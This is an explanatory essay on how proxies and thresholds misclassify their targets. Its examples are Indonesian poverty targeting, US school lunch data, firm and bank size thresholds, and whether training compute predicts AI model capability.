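Noise in a measurement makes the proxy's values more spread out than the target's, while a regression makes them less spread out. For each household, it predicts the average for households with the same traits, and averages vary less than individual households do. The predictions therefore bunch towards the middle, so the poorest households look better off than they are and the richest look poorer.

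R² also gives the size of this compression. In a least-squares regression the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, and it follows that

average predicted distance from the mean = R² × actual distance from the mean.

If R² is 0.5, households two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the poorest 2%, will on average have predictions only one standard deviation below it.

Suppose that consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which economists normally use, and that the poorest 20% of households are below the poverty line. A test with an R² of 0.5 that selects every household whose predicted consumption is below the line will select only about 12% of households. It will miss about 61% of the poor, and a third of the households it selects won't be poor. Even a household two standard deviations below the mean has a 38% chance of being left out.

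The government can instead fix the number of places and give them to the 20% of households with the lowest scores. Exclusion error then falls to about 43% and inclusion error rises to the same figure, because a household that isn't poor takes the place of each poor household left out.

The households that a test like this misses have often become poor recently, because the test relies on durable possessions and so detects long-term poverty better than recent misfortune. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, give the example of a family that becomes poor because a member falls ill and can't work, but still lives in a large house, which reflects what the family could afford some years ago.

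Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test*, assessed several versions of the method with survey data from nine African countries. The standard version helped filter out people who weren't poor but excluded many who were, and so did less to reduce poverty. Their simulations used a budget that could have ended poverty if the government had known every household's consumption, yet the poverty rate stayed at about three quarters of its original level or higher.

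They found that methods designed with the poor in mind generally did better. One is quantile regression, which can predict a low point in the range of consumption among similar households instead of the average, so the formula fits poor households more closely. If the cut-off stays the same, the lower predictions also put more households of every kind below it, and the resulting increase in inclusion error offsets part of any gain in coverage.

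Even a perfect prediction of household consumption would miss some poor people. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) point out in a magazine article that data on a household may be an unreliable guide to how the individuals in it live. For example, a woman who eats last in a family just above the poverty line counts as not poor.

### A randomized comparison in Indonesia

A government can't learn from a simulation whether another method would have done better in the same villages. Alatas and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in 640 Indonesian subvillages, neighbourhoods of about 54 households each, across three provinces. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the funds from the government's earlier cash programme went to households that weren't poor, and that the programme missed 47% of the poor. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in it because of protests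 over the lists of recipients.

In the experiment, each selected household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, or slightly more than a day's wage. The researchers fixed the number of payments in each subvillage beforehand, at about 30% of households on average, and randomly assigned each subvillage to one of three methods of choosing recipients.

In 209 subvillages, government workers visited every household and recorded 49 indicators for a proxy means test. The test's formulas differed by district and had an average R² of 0.48.

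In 214 subvillages, the residents decided at a meeting which households would get the money. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the best-off households and the other for the poorest. He drew cards with the households' names in random order and asked where each one belonged compared with those already on the string. The households closest to the poor end got the money. Meetings took 1.7 hours on average.

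The remaining 217 subvillages used a hybrid method. Residents first ranked every household. Government workers then visited the lowest-ranked ones, up to one and a half times the number of payments available, and the proxy formula determined which of them received payments.

Before this, an independent survey firm had measured the consumption of 5,756 households: eight chosen at random in each subvillage, plus the subvillage head's. About 35% of them were below a poverty line close to $2 a day, adjusted for purchasing power.

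| | Proxy means test | Village ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out (exclusion error) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Non-poor households that got the money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Recipients who were not poor (inclusion error) | about 41% | about 48% | about 46% |

Alatas and colleagues use "inclusion error" for the third row. The last row converts their figures into a share of recipients.

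A lottery for the same number of payments would have missed 70% of the poor, and 65% of its winners would not have been poor. The proxy means test did clearly better, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Some of this apparent error comes from mistakes in the consumption survey used to check the test. Alatas and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate the true error rates. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because the survey's mistakes were the same in all three groups.

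The proxy means test was only slightly more accurate than the other methods. The difference in total errors was only marginally significant, and the difference in exclusion error could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap came from households near the poverty line. Across all three methods, 59% of poor households close to the line missed out, compared with 46% of the poorest, so errors were more common near the line but also frequent far below it.

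The researchers simulated a monthly payment of 100,000 rupiah, the amount the national programme had paid, to see whether the difference mattered for poverty. The payment would have cut the share of poor people from 33.9% to 31.5% with the proxy means test and to 32.0% with either of the other methods. The gap between the methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the villagers meant by poverty

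The village meetings were less accurate by the government's measure but much more popular. They drew 60% fewer complaints than the proxy means test, and villagers wanted fewer changes to the list. To test whether local leaders steered the money to their friends, the researchers limited half of the meetings to leaders chosen by the subvillage head. The error rate was the same as when everybody was invited. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money under the village method than under the proxy means test, whatever their consumption.

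Tiredness explains some of the extra errors. Because the cards came up in random order, the researchers could compare households ranked early with those ranked late. Error rates were five to ten percentage points lower for the first household than for those ranked in the second half of the meeting. At the start, the villagers made slightly fewer errors than the formula.

This was mainly because villagers and officials disagreed about who was poor. Alatas and colleagues had asked the surveyed households to rank one another in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then measured how closely each method's final ranking matched these opinions, using a correlation that equals 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

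| Final ranking compared with | Proxy means test | Village ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among households with the same consumption per person, the villagers considered a household poorer if its head was a widow or had little schooling, or if a member was disabled or seriously ill. They considered a household richer if it had relatives among the local elite, who could presumably help in a bad year. They also thought larger households were better off, since people who live together share costs, whereas the government's measure divided consumption by the number of people. The villagers seem to have judged how well a family could earn and cope in future, while the survey recorded its recent consumption.

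The villagers' rankings predicted consumption even after the researchers had controlled for every variable in the government's formula, so the villagers knew things about consumption that the formula left out. This makes it less likely that they were simply bad at judging consumption and relied on clues like widowhood instead.

Some of the measured error therefore reflects disagreement about what poverty means. Putting a widow who consumes $2.20 a day on the list is a mistake if poverty means consumption below $2, but leaving her off may be the mistake if it means being unable to withstand a bad harvest. Consumption data cannot settle which definition a programme should use.

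The hybrid was no better than the village meetings at identifying households with low consumption, and it was much less popular. A second test is useful when it measures the same target more accurately, but here the formula shortened the villagers' list using a different idea of poverty from the one they had used to draw it up.

### Other ways of finding the poor

An alternative to the proxy means test is to let people select themselves by applying for aid. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, compared the two approaches in a later Indonesian trial in 600 villages. Applicants who received aid were poorer than recipients under the proxy means test, and the application system cost less to run. Applying takes time, and well-off people who expect to fail the check have little reason to do it.

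Researchers have also used existing data in place of household visits. During the pandemic, Togo's government used satellite images to find the poorest areas and mobile-phone records to find the poorest people within them. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, checked the phone method against surveys. The phone method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, but would have made 9% to 35% more than a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. In Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, also found phone data less accurate than the proxy means test, though cheaper.

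Phone data are therefore most attractive where there are no household data, or where money has to go out within days. They also create a new way of missing people, since someone without a phone has no record to score.

### When a bad test still beats paying everyone

Governments could reduce exclusion errors from around 50% to zero by dropping the test and paying everyone, which is the extreme case of a loose cut-off. But on a fixed budget, each payment gets smaller as more households qualify.

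Suppose a town of 1,000 households, 350 of them poor, has a budget of $30,000. Its proxy means test selects 300 households, 170 of them poor, which is close to the Indonesian results.

| | Pay everyone | Pay the 300 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | $30 | $100 |
| Total reaching poor households | $10,500 | $17,000 |
| Poor households that get nothing | 0 | 180 |

Hanna and Olken conclude from their Indonesian and Peruvian data that targeted payments may do substantially more for welfare than universal ones, despite the errors in the poverty test, because a given budget delivers much larger transfers to the poor. The poor as a group get 62% more money under the flawed test. The researchers also name two drawbacks. Some families get $100 while equally poor families get nothing, and a family that becomes slightly better off can lose the payment, which works like a tax on earning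 more.

The argument holds only if the test identifies poor households better than a lottery would and costs little compared with the payments. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues put the cost of an annual proxy means test at about 7,000 rupiah per recipient per month. That is 7% of the national programme's monthly payment, but over a year it comes to about 84,000 rupiah, far more than a single payment of 30,000.

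The comparison also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to a family that has already received some money. Suppose that every doubling of a poor household's consumption is worth the same, and ignore what the payments do for everyone else. In the town above, the flawed test does more good than universal payment unless $30 would more than double what a typical poor household consumes. With payments that large, the harm of leaving 180 poor households with nothing outweighs the benefit of giving the other 170 extra money.

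Where most adults pay income tax, the government can give everyone a payment and tax it back from the better-off. Hanna and Olken point out that this is hard where four fifths of workers are outside the income tax. Families at the 5th and 70th percentiles of income would both keep the whole payment, and a small group of taxpayers would have to finance it.

The African results are less favourable to targeting. Brown and colleagues found that paying everyone, or using a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much as the proxy means tests. Both studies hold the budget constant. If voters would support a larger budget for a programme that includes them, the $30 in the table is too low. The household surveys used in both studies cannot show whether voters would do so.

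### School lunch forms as a measure of poverty

US schools have long measured poverty by whether children qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, a much rougher measure than the tax records the country has for most families. Under the National School Lunch Program, a child gets free lunch if the household's income is below 130% of the federal poverty line, and a reduced-price lunch if it is between 130% and 185%, according to *Capturing more than poverty* (2017), a Census Bureau working paper. Schools have to keep a list of these children in order to feed them, and *A minute with Thad Domina* (2018), a UNC School of Education interview with the education researcher Thurston Domina, describes how the programme became a source of data on disadvantage.

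Domina and his colleagues found that 70% of recent articles in *Educational Researcher* that reported students' social background used lunch status to do so. Many federal and state funding streams also depend on the share of a school's students who qualify for subsidized lunch. Yet Domina told the UNC School of Education that nobody really knew how well lunch status matched other measures of disadvantage.

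His team checked it by linking school records to income tax returns for 8th graders (about 13 years old) in one California district and for students across Oregon. *A Poor Proxy for Poverty*, an early account of the project, reports that the researchers could match more than 90% of the California students. According to Viadero's (2018) summary of the results in *Poverty Indicators*, the lunch categories captured little of the variation in household income.

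Domina told the news site K-12 Dive that many students from very low-income families don't enrol, that many from fairly high-income families do, and that the problems were far worse than he had imagined. In the California district, 13% of the students who had not signed up appeared to be eligible. The exclusion error is a different figure, the share of eligible students who had not signed up. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students sign up and 350 of them are truly eligible. If 13% of the other 500, or 65 students, are also eligible, the exclusion error is 65 out of 415, or about 16%.

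Even a perfectly accurate list of students' meal categories would group together families with very different incomes. A family with almost no income and a family at 125% of the poverty line both fall into the free category, and every family above 185% falls into the group that pays full price, however high its income.

Some apparent errors arise because families report current income on the lunch form, while a tax return covers a whole year. A family whose main earner loses a job in August can honestly qualify in September and still report a comfortable income for the year. Other errors are real mistakes or false statements, and districts check only a small sample of the forms.

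Tax data measured income better, but Domina's team found that lunch status better predicted achievement in school. Viadero mentions that this may be because lunch status picks up forms of educational disadvantage, such as unstable income, that a year's total on a tax return doesn't show. The Indonesian villagers, similarly, knew about hardships that didn't show in a family's consumption. Lunch status is therefore unreliable for studying how money affects learning, but it may be better than tax data for researchers who only want to allow for students' disadvantages when comparing schools.

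### From lunch lists to achievement gaps and budgets

Education officials report an achievement gap between students who qualify for subsidized lunch and students who don't. Lunch status is an imperfect measure of poverty, and its errors aren't random, since it predicts achievement in ways that income doesn't. The reported gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the true gap between poor students and others, whereas random errors would make it smaller.

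One cause of bias is using lunch status from a single year. Michelmore and Dynarski (2017), in *The Gap Within the Gap*, traced Michigan's 8th graders back to kindergarten. Nearly 60% had qualified for subsidized lunch at least once, but only 14% had qualified every year. Students who had always qualified scored 0.94 standard deviations below those who never had, and 0.23 below those who had qualified in some years. The 0.94 gap was about a third larger than the gap based on current lunch status alone.

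Survey data suggested that children who will spend more years on subsidized lunch score lower because they already live in poorer households, rather than because each additional year of poverty does more harm. Michelmore and Dynarski found almost the same pattern in the same students' 3rd-grade scores, five years earlier, before the later differences in exposure could have had any effect. Counting a student's years on subsidized lunch therefore turns a crude yes-or-no measure into a rough scale of income, using records that schools already hold.

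The same weakness affects school funding. For example, two schools of the same size might each have half of their students qualify this year. In one, most of those students have qualified since kindergarten, while in the other most qualify for only a year or two when a parent is between jobs. A formula that pays per eligible student gives both schools the same amount, although the first has much more hardship to deal with.

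Schools with equal poverty also receive different amounts of money when their sign-up rates differ. Suppose a state pays schools $1,000 for each student signed up for free lunch. An elementary school and a high school each have 250 eligible students, but 90% sign up at the elementary school and only 70% at the high school, because teenagers are more embarrassed to be seen with a free lunch. The elementary school gets $225,000 and the high school $175,000. If the state instead divides a fixed sum among its schools, an error in one school's count also changes what the others receive.

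### The Community Eligibility Provision

In 2010 Congress created the Community Eligibility Provision, which became available to schools nationwide in 2014. It lets a school with many poor students give free meals to all students without collecting income forms. At first, at least 40% of a school's students had to be "identified students", meaning children whom officials already know to be eligible because, for example, their families receive food assistance or they are homeless or in foster care. In 2023 the Department of Agriculture lowered the minimum to 25%.

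In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, 600 qualified under the old forms and 450 are identified without them. Lunch is now free for every student. The federal government multiplies the identified share, 45%, by 1.6 as a rough allowance for families who would have qualified only by filling in a form. It therefore pays the full rate for 72% of the meals and a much lower rate for the rest.

This serves the programme's purpose better, because no hungry child goes without lunch over a missing form. But the lunch list no longer measures poverty. If the state records every child who gets free lunch as disadvantaged, the school's poverty rate rises from 60% to 100% even though no family has become poorer. The same school's rate would also vary with the state's method of counting. A state that kept collecting income forms might still report 60%, while one that counted only identified students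 might report 45%.

The change can also alter the measured achievement gap even when no student's score changes. Suppose a state has 4,000 poor students who average 40 points on a test and 6,000 others who average 60, a gap of 20. Schools with 1,200 of the poor students and 800 of the others join the provision, and the state reclassifies those 800 as poor. If the 800 average 60, the measured gap falls to about 17 points, which may be mistaken for progress among poor students. If they average only 45, perhaps because their families earn just too much to qualify, the gap grows to about 21.

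Comparisons over time are especially risky because schools join the provision in different years. If one school's poverty rate jumps, a researcher can check whether the school joined that year. In a state average, the jumps together look like a steady rise in poverty.

Spiegel, Clark and colleagues, in *Measuring School Economic Disadvantage*, tested possible replacements by linking all of Oregon's public school students to tax records. The best widely available measure of a school's disadvantage was direct certification, the share of students officials match to other aid programmes. These programmes usually check incomes more carefully than a school does, and the match doesn't depend on whether the school serves free lunch to everyone.

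Direct certification misses poor families who never apply for food assistance or whose immigration status bars them from it. The count also changes whenever lawmakers change who can get food assistance, even if the same people are poor. And since direct certification finds fewer students than the old forms did, a state that switches to it has to reset the amounts in its funding formula or many schools will lose money.

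### Error rates before and after people adapt

The studies measured errors in poverty tests and school lunch lists in particular places at particular times, and both the tests and the lists can go out of date. Indonesia and Peru repeat their household surveys for aid programmes only about every three years, so a family that loses its income shortly after a visit may keep its old score for most of that time.

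People's reactions to the test are harder to allow for. Households in the Indonesian experiment answered the consumption survey before anyone told them about the payments, and even the interviewers didn't know about the experiment. This made the answers more honest, but it also means the error rates come from people who had almost no reason to mislead anyone. Even after they learned of the payment, they had little reason to, because it was a single payment of $3. In a national programme that pays every month, a family that has learned which possessions count may hide its motorbike before the interviewer visits. Alatas and colleagues note that earlier research found manipulation in some proxy means tests. They leave open whether it would develop under a system like theirs, with a fixed number of payments per village, and whether village meetings would be less vulnerable to it.

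School lists are open to similar pressure. A principal whose budget depends on how many students are listed has good reason to collect every missing lunch form but little reason to question a doubtful one. That would lower exclusion error and raise inclusion error in her school, and an error rate measured before the funding rule took effect would not reflect either change. To learn how much schools react, researchers have to repeat the check after the rule has been in force for some years, or look for signs of adjustment in the records the rule produces.

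## Observation of rules in force: firms and banks near a threshold

The Indonesian villagers had one small payment at stake and no time to prepare for the test, whereas a company's managers usually know what the law will require at the next size threshold and can plan for it years ahead. Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the reasoning applies to any proxy. Once a rule depends on a proxy, people look for the easiest way to change the proxy, which may leave the target unchanged.

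### How to measure bunching

Goodhart's law doesn't give the size of the effect, so researchers estimate it from records. The usual sign is *bunching*, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose extra duties begin at 50 employees, and the number of firms falls steadily with size, so that about 100 firms should have 49 employees. If the records show 160, the excess is 60. Researchers can check this figure by seeing whether about 60 firms are missing from the expected number with 50 or more employees.

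The expected figure of 100 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same economy without the rule. Researchers estimate it from cases further from the threshold, where a small change would bring no advantage. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014; journal version 2018) does this for cars in Japan.

Japan's fuel-economy standard gets easier in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of the two schedules in the study, the standard was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at that weight. Each manufacturer had to meet the average of its cars' standards. A single standard for every car would have cost the makers of large cars much more, so weight serves as a proxy for how hard it is to comply. But a manufacturer can get an easier standard by making a car slightly heavier.

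Ito and Sallee had the weight of every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They counted the versions in each 10 kg band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands where a step begins. They first estimated the excess at each step as the actual count minus the height of the curve. This estimate is too high because the extra versions came from lighter bands, and their absence there pulls the curve down. They therefore raised the curve over those lighter bands until the total under it matched the actual number of versions, and repeated the calculation until the results stopped changing.

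At 1,520 kg, the curve predicts about 104 versions for 2001 to 2008, but there were about 389. The 285 extra versions had gained an average of 115 kg. Across the whole market, about 10% of versions had gained weight, by 110 kg on average. The true gain may be larger, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule, with most of its steps at different weights, and the spikes moved to the new steps. This suggests that carmakers had favoured 1,520 kg because of the standard and not for some other reason. A new subsidy for individual models used the same steps as the new schedule, so the later spikes may be due as much to the subsidy as to the standard, but only the standard can explain the earlier ones.

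Heavier cars burn more fuel, so this response worked against the rule's target. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra deaths at roughly $1 billion a year, assuming the affected versions sell as well as the others. But they also found that if manufacturers can't trade credits with one another, a weight-based standard spreads the cost of saving fuel more evenly than a single standard, and it did better overall in their simulations despite the added weight.

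A rule can distort behaviour without causing bunching. Since 2012, American fuel-economy standards have depended on a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, and the required fuel economy falls smoothly as footprint increases. Manufacturers still gain by making cars larger, but no particular size offers a special advantage, so cars don't bunch at any one size. Bunching can also occur in the quantity that a rule is meant to improve. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjust fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment.

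### Fifty employees in France

In the years that the French studies cover, a firm that reached 50 employees had to organise elections for a works council, set up a health and safety committee, and share profits with its employees. The works council represents the staff and has a budget of 0.2% of the payroll. In the tax records, the number of firms spikes at 48 and 49 employees, then drops at 50 and stays lower at larger sizes.

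In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of the duties using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their model assumes that better managers run larger firms. If a firm would have had 55 employees without the law but stays at 49, its owner gives up some profit, which makes sense only if the duties would cost more. They could therefore infer the cost of the duties, including the cost to larger firms that comply, from the shape of the spike and the gap above it. They found it equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) cites the same research for a total cost of 3.4% of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019.

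This calculation works only if the firms in the spike really have 49 employees. Employers report their own headcount on the tax form. They must also declare each employee separately to the social security system, with dates and hours, and can be fined heavily for mistakes in these declarations. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from these payroll records, using the tax form's definition, and found that the spike at 49 disappeared.

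The two counts seldom matched exactly at any size, so many of the differences are probably honest mistakes. But careless counting would not produce the pattern found around the threshold. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% near the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on. Smaller jumps were still visible more than 20 employees above the threshold.

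Noisy payroll data could also have obscured a real spike. Some firms that truly had 49 employees would then appear in it with 48, and the number of firms that seemed to over-report by one would jump. Askenazy and his co-authors looked for such a jump and found none.

A false headcount on the tax form carries little risk, because the figure rarely affects the tax due and inspectors don't check it. It also helps the firm avoid its duties. The legal threshold is based on full-time equivalents, not headcount, and outsiders can't calculate these, so unions and employees have to rely on the published tax figure. By law, only an auditor appointed by the works council can see all the records needed to prove that the firm should have a works council, and a firm without a council has no such auditor.

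The share of firms that had a works council, or had tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount reached 50, but barely changed where the payroll count reached 50. Even among firms with about 70 full-time-equivalent employees, more than half had filed no election report.

A correct count can also be hard to establish. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor counted 50.31, 50.00 and 50.14 employees in three crucial months, and the employer's auditor counted 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court ruled in their favor in 2017.

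If many firms in the spike are larger than they declare, the spike exaggerates how much growth the threshold prevents. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-declared later grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't. But the under-declaring firms had been growing faster beforehand, so this comparison can't prove that the threshold has no effect on growth. Firms that declared 50 or more employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. Works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of this. Much of that money goes to employees, so it is more a loss to the owners than to the economy. The researchers accept that the duties have a cost, and they note that Garicano's team ran a check with a payroll-based count. The evidence for misreporting is strong, but it doesn't give a new estimate of the total cost.

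A firm can stay below a threshold by limiting its size or by misreporting it, and the effects differ. If a firm stops hiring at 49 employees, its record is accurate and the law applies as written, but some people don't get jobs. If a firm has 55 employees and declares 49, nobody loses a job, but 55 people go without a works council, and anyone who uses the tax data undercounts medium-sized firms. Better audits would catch only the second firm. An AI developer close to a compute threshold could likewise train a smaller model, which would probably be less capable, or leave some operations out of its count, which wouldn't affect the model's capability.

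The excess at 49 employees is an estimate of how many firms responded to the law. Neither kind of bunching gives the rule's error rate, and a threshold with no bunching could still be in the wrong place. To find out how many firms the law misclassifies, researchers would also have to know which firms' employees most need a works council, and they can't learn that from a firm's size.

### Bank size and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

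When a large bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and depositors may withdraw from other banks. In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress used total assets as a proxy for this danger and told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set tougher standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to groups with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest standards in Category IV.

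Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance, and its bonds lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

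In April the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The cover letter describes the failure as "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", and the review also attributes it to weak supervision and the looser rules. To judge the effect of the rules, Federal Reserve staff worked out what requirements the bank would have faced without the 2018 law and the changes that followed it.

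| Requirement | Without the 2018 law and later changes | Rules in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full requirement | None yet |
| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Reduce regulatory capital | Bank may leave them out |
| Plan for winding up the whole group | Required | Not required |

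The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money that would flow out in a month of stress. The full requirement is 100%. Silicon Valley Bank would have had a ratio of about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, shortfalls of roughly $8 billion and $14 billion. Counting its paper losses would have cut the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

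However, the old asset threshold would not have triggered the full liquidity requirement. That requirement applied to banks with either at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank met only the second condition, from the second quarter of 2020. The Federal Reserve adds that the bank might have held down its size or foreign exposure to avoid the stricter rules, much as French firms are said to stop at 49 employees. The missing $14 billion was also only a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. More liquid assets might still have helped by making depositors less nervous to begin with.

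It is also uncertain whether earlier stress tests would have exposed the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, whereas rising rates caused part of the bank's losses. Under the old rules, the bank would also have had to run its own tests with scenarios suited to its business, and those might have covered rising rates.

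Supervisors had already found many of the weaknesses. According to the Federal Reserve, they had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. Supervisors identified problems with interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations but did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. Changing an asset threshold would not have corrected those ratings.

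The threshold contributed to the delay. When the bank outgrew the group for smaller banks, a new team of supervisors took over and needed time to make its own assessment. The good ratings the bank had received when it was smaller made a downgrade harder. The rules also gave the bank a long transition period, so its first stress test was not due until 2024, about three years after its average assets passed $100 billion.

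The bank's managers removed protection against rising interest rates and had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis. When the bank's internal measures showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind the measures and left much of the risk in place, an example of Goodhart's law within a single company.

How much blame the 2018 law deserves is still disputed. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, the American Action Forum think tank's response to the review, points instead to inflation and to the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions. The Federal Reserve says stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but may not have prevented its failure. That is a reasonable reading of the figures. The looser rules removed several chances to catch the problem, but the bank's managers created it, and supervisors who knew about much of it acted too slowly.

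The case is also hard to classify as a hit or a miss. The bank was below the $250 billion threshold but above the $100 billion one, and the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes it as a bank that faced heightened standards because of its size and failed anyway. Even a clear miss would not give an error rate, because other dangerous banks may have survived only through luck with interest rates or depositors.

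### Scoring banks on several indicators

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, scores the world's largest banks on several indicators instead of size alone. It gives equal weight to five categories: size, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace (such as payments), complexity, and cross-border business. In each category, a bank's score is essentially its share of the total for a sample of large banks. A bank with an average share of at least 1.3% counts as systemically important for the whole world and has to hold extra capital.

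Suppose one bank has 2% of the total for size, 4% for hard-to-replace services and 3% in each of the other three categories. Its average is 3%, well above the threshold. A second bank has 3% for size but only 0.5% in each of the other categories, so its average is 1% and it falls below the threshold even though it is larger. A rule based on assets alone would rank the two the other way round. A bank also finds it harder to manipulate the score through a single number, although it can still cut back whichever activity is cheapest to reduce before the reporting date.

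This score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and largely leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. Silicon Valley Bank would have scored low because its business was fairly simple and mostly American. Its worst weaknesses were interest-rate risk and uninsured depositors who could withdraw their money within hours, and the score has no category for either. Combining several indicators reduces errors only if they include the features that make the target dangerous.

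The Federal Reserve's 2019 categories also combined total assets, cross-border activity, off-balance-sheet commitments, assets outside the bank itself, and short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large lenders and depositors who can withdraw it quickly. The funding indicator came closest to detecting the problem. Silicon Valley Bank passed the $50 billion line for such funding in December 2022, three months before the run. According to the Federal Reserve, this would have subjected the bank to a liquidity requirement at 70% of full strength, but only from the fourth quarter of 2023. The bank already met that requirement, with a ratio of about 103%, so even immediate enforcement would not have forced it to hold more liquid assets.

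## Statistics across AI models: does training compute predict capability?

No list of dangerous AI models exists, so nobody can count how many of them a compute threshold misses. But researchers can use compute estimates and test scores for hundreds of models to check each step between compute and danger separately.

### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's prediction error is called its loss. If the model gave a probability of 1 in 4 to the token that came next, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a loss of about 0.7. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

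Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used form of the scaling law for loss:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α were 0.3, using ten times as many parameters would cut the second term by about half. Another tenfold increase would halve it again, so each tenfold increase would reduce the loss by about half as much as the one before.

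Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models.

Researchers usually fit these laws to models that one team trained with one method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers many teams, using over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. Its chart of 231 models, reproduced in Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, shows a clear trend towards lower loss in larger training runs. Better algorithms also reduced loss, but the growth in compute contributed more. The link between compute and loss is the best supported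 in the chain, but it is also the furthest from lawmakers' concerns, because predicting encyclopedia articles well doesn't in itself make a model dangerous.

### From loss to test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Researchers often predict scores from loss using an S-shaped curve. A weak model scores no better than guessing, and a small reduction in loss doesn't change its score. In the middle of the curve, the same reduction raises the score a lot, and near the top there is little left to gain. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list exceptions, including tests where scores level off while loss keeps falling and a few where larger models do worse than smaller ones.

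According to Erben and colleagues, who draw on a 2024 analysis by David Owen, training compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. The correlation is strong enough to predict benchmark results, but compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. Averaging helps because the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out. If each of 100 tasks has an independent random error of 20 percentage points, the error in the average is 2 points. A regulator worried about one particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks, doesn't get this benefit.

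*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examines how closely different skills rise together. The study compared 77 models from 21 families (sets of models that share a training method but differ in size), using their scores in general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other areas. A single weighted average of these scores, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. A model that is good at one of these tests is therefore usually good at the others, which gives some support to the idea of "general capability".

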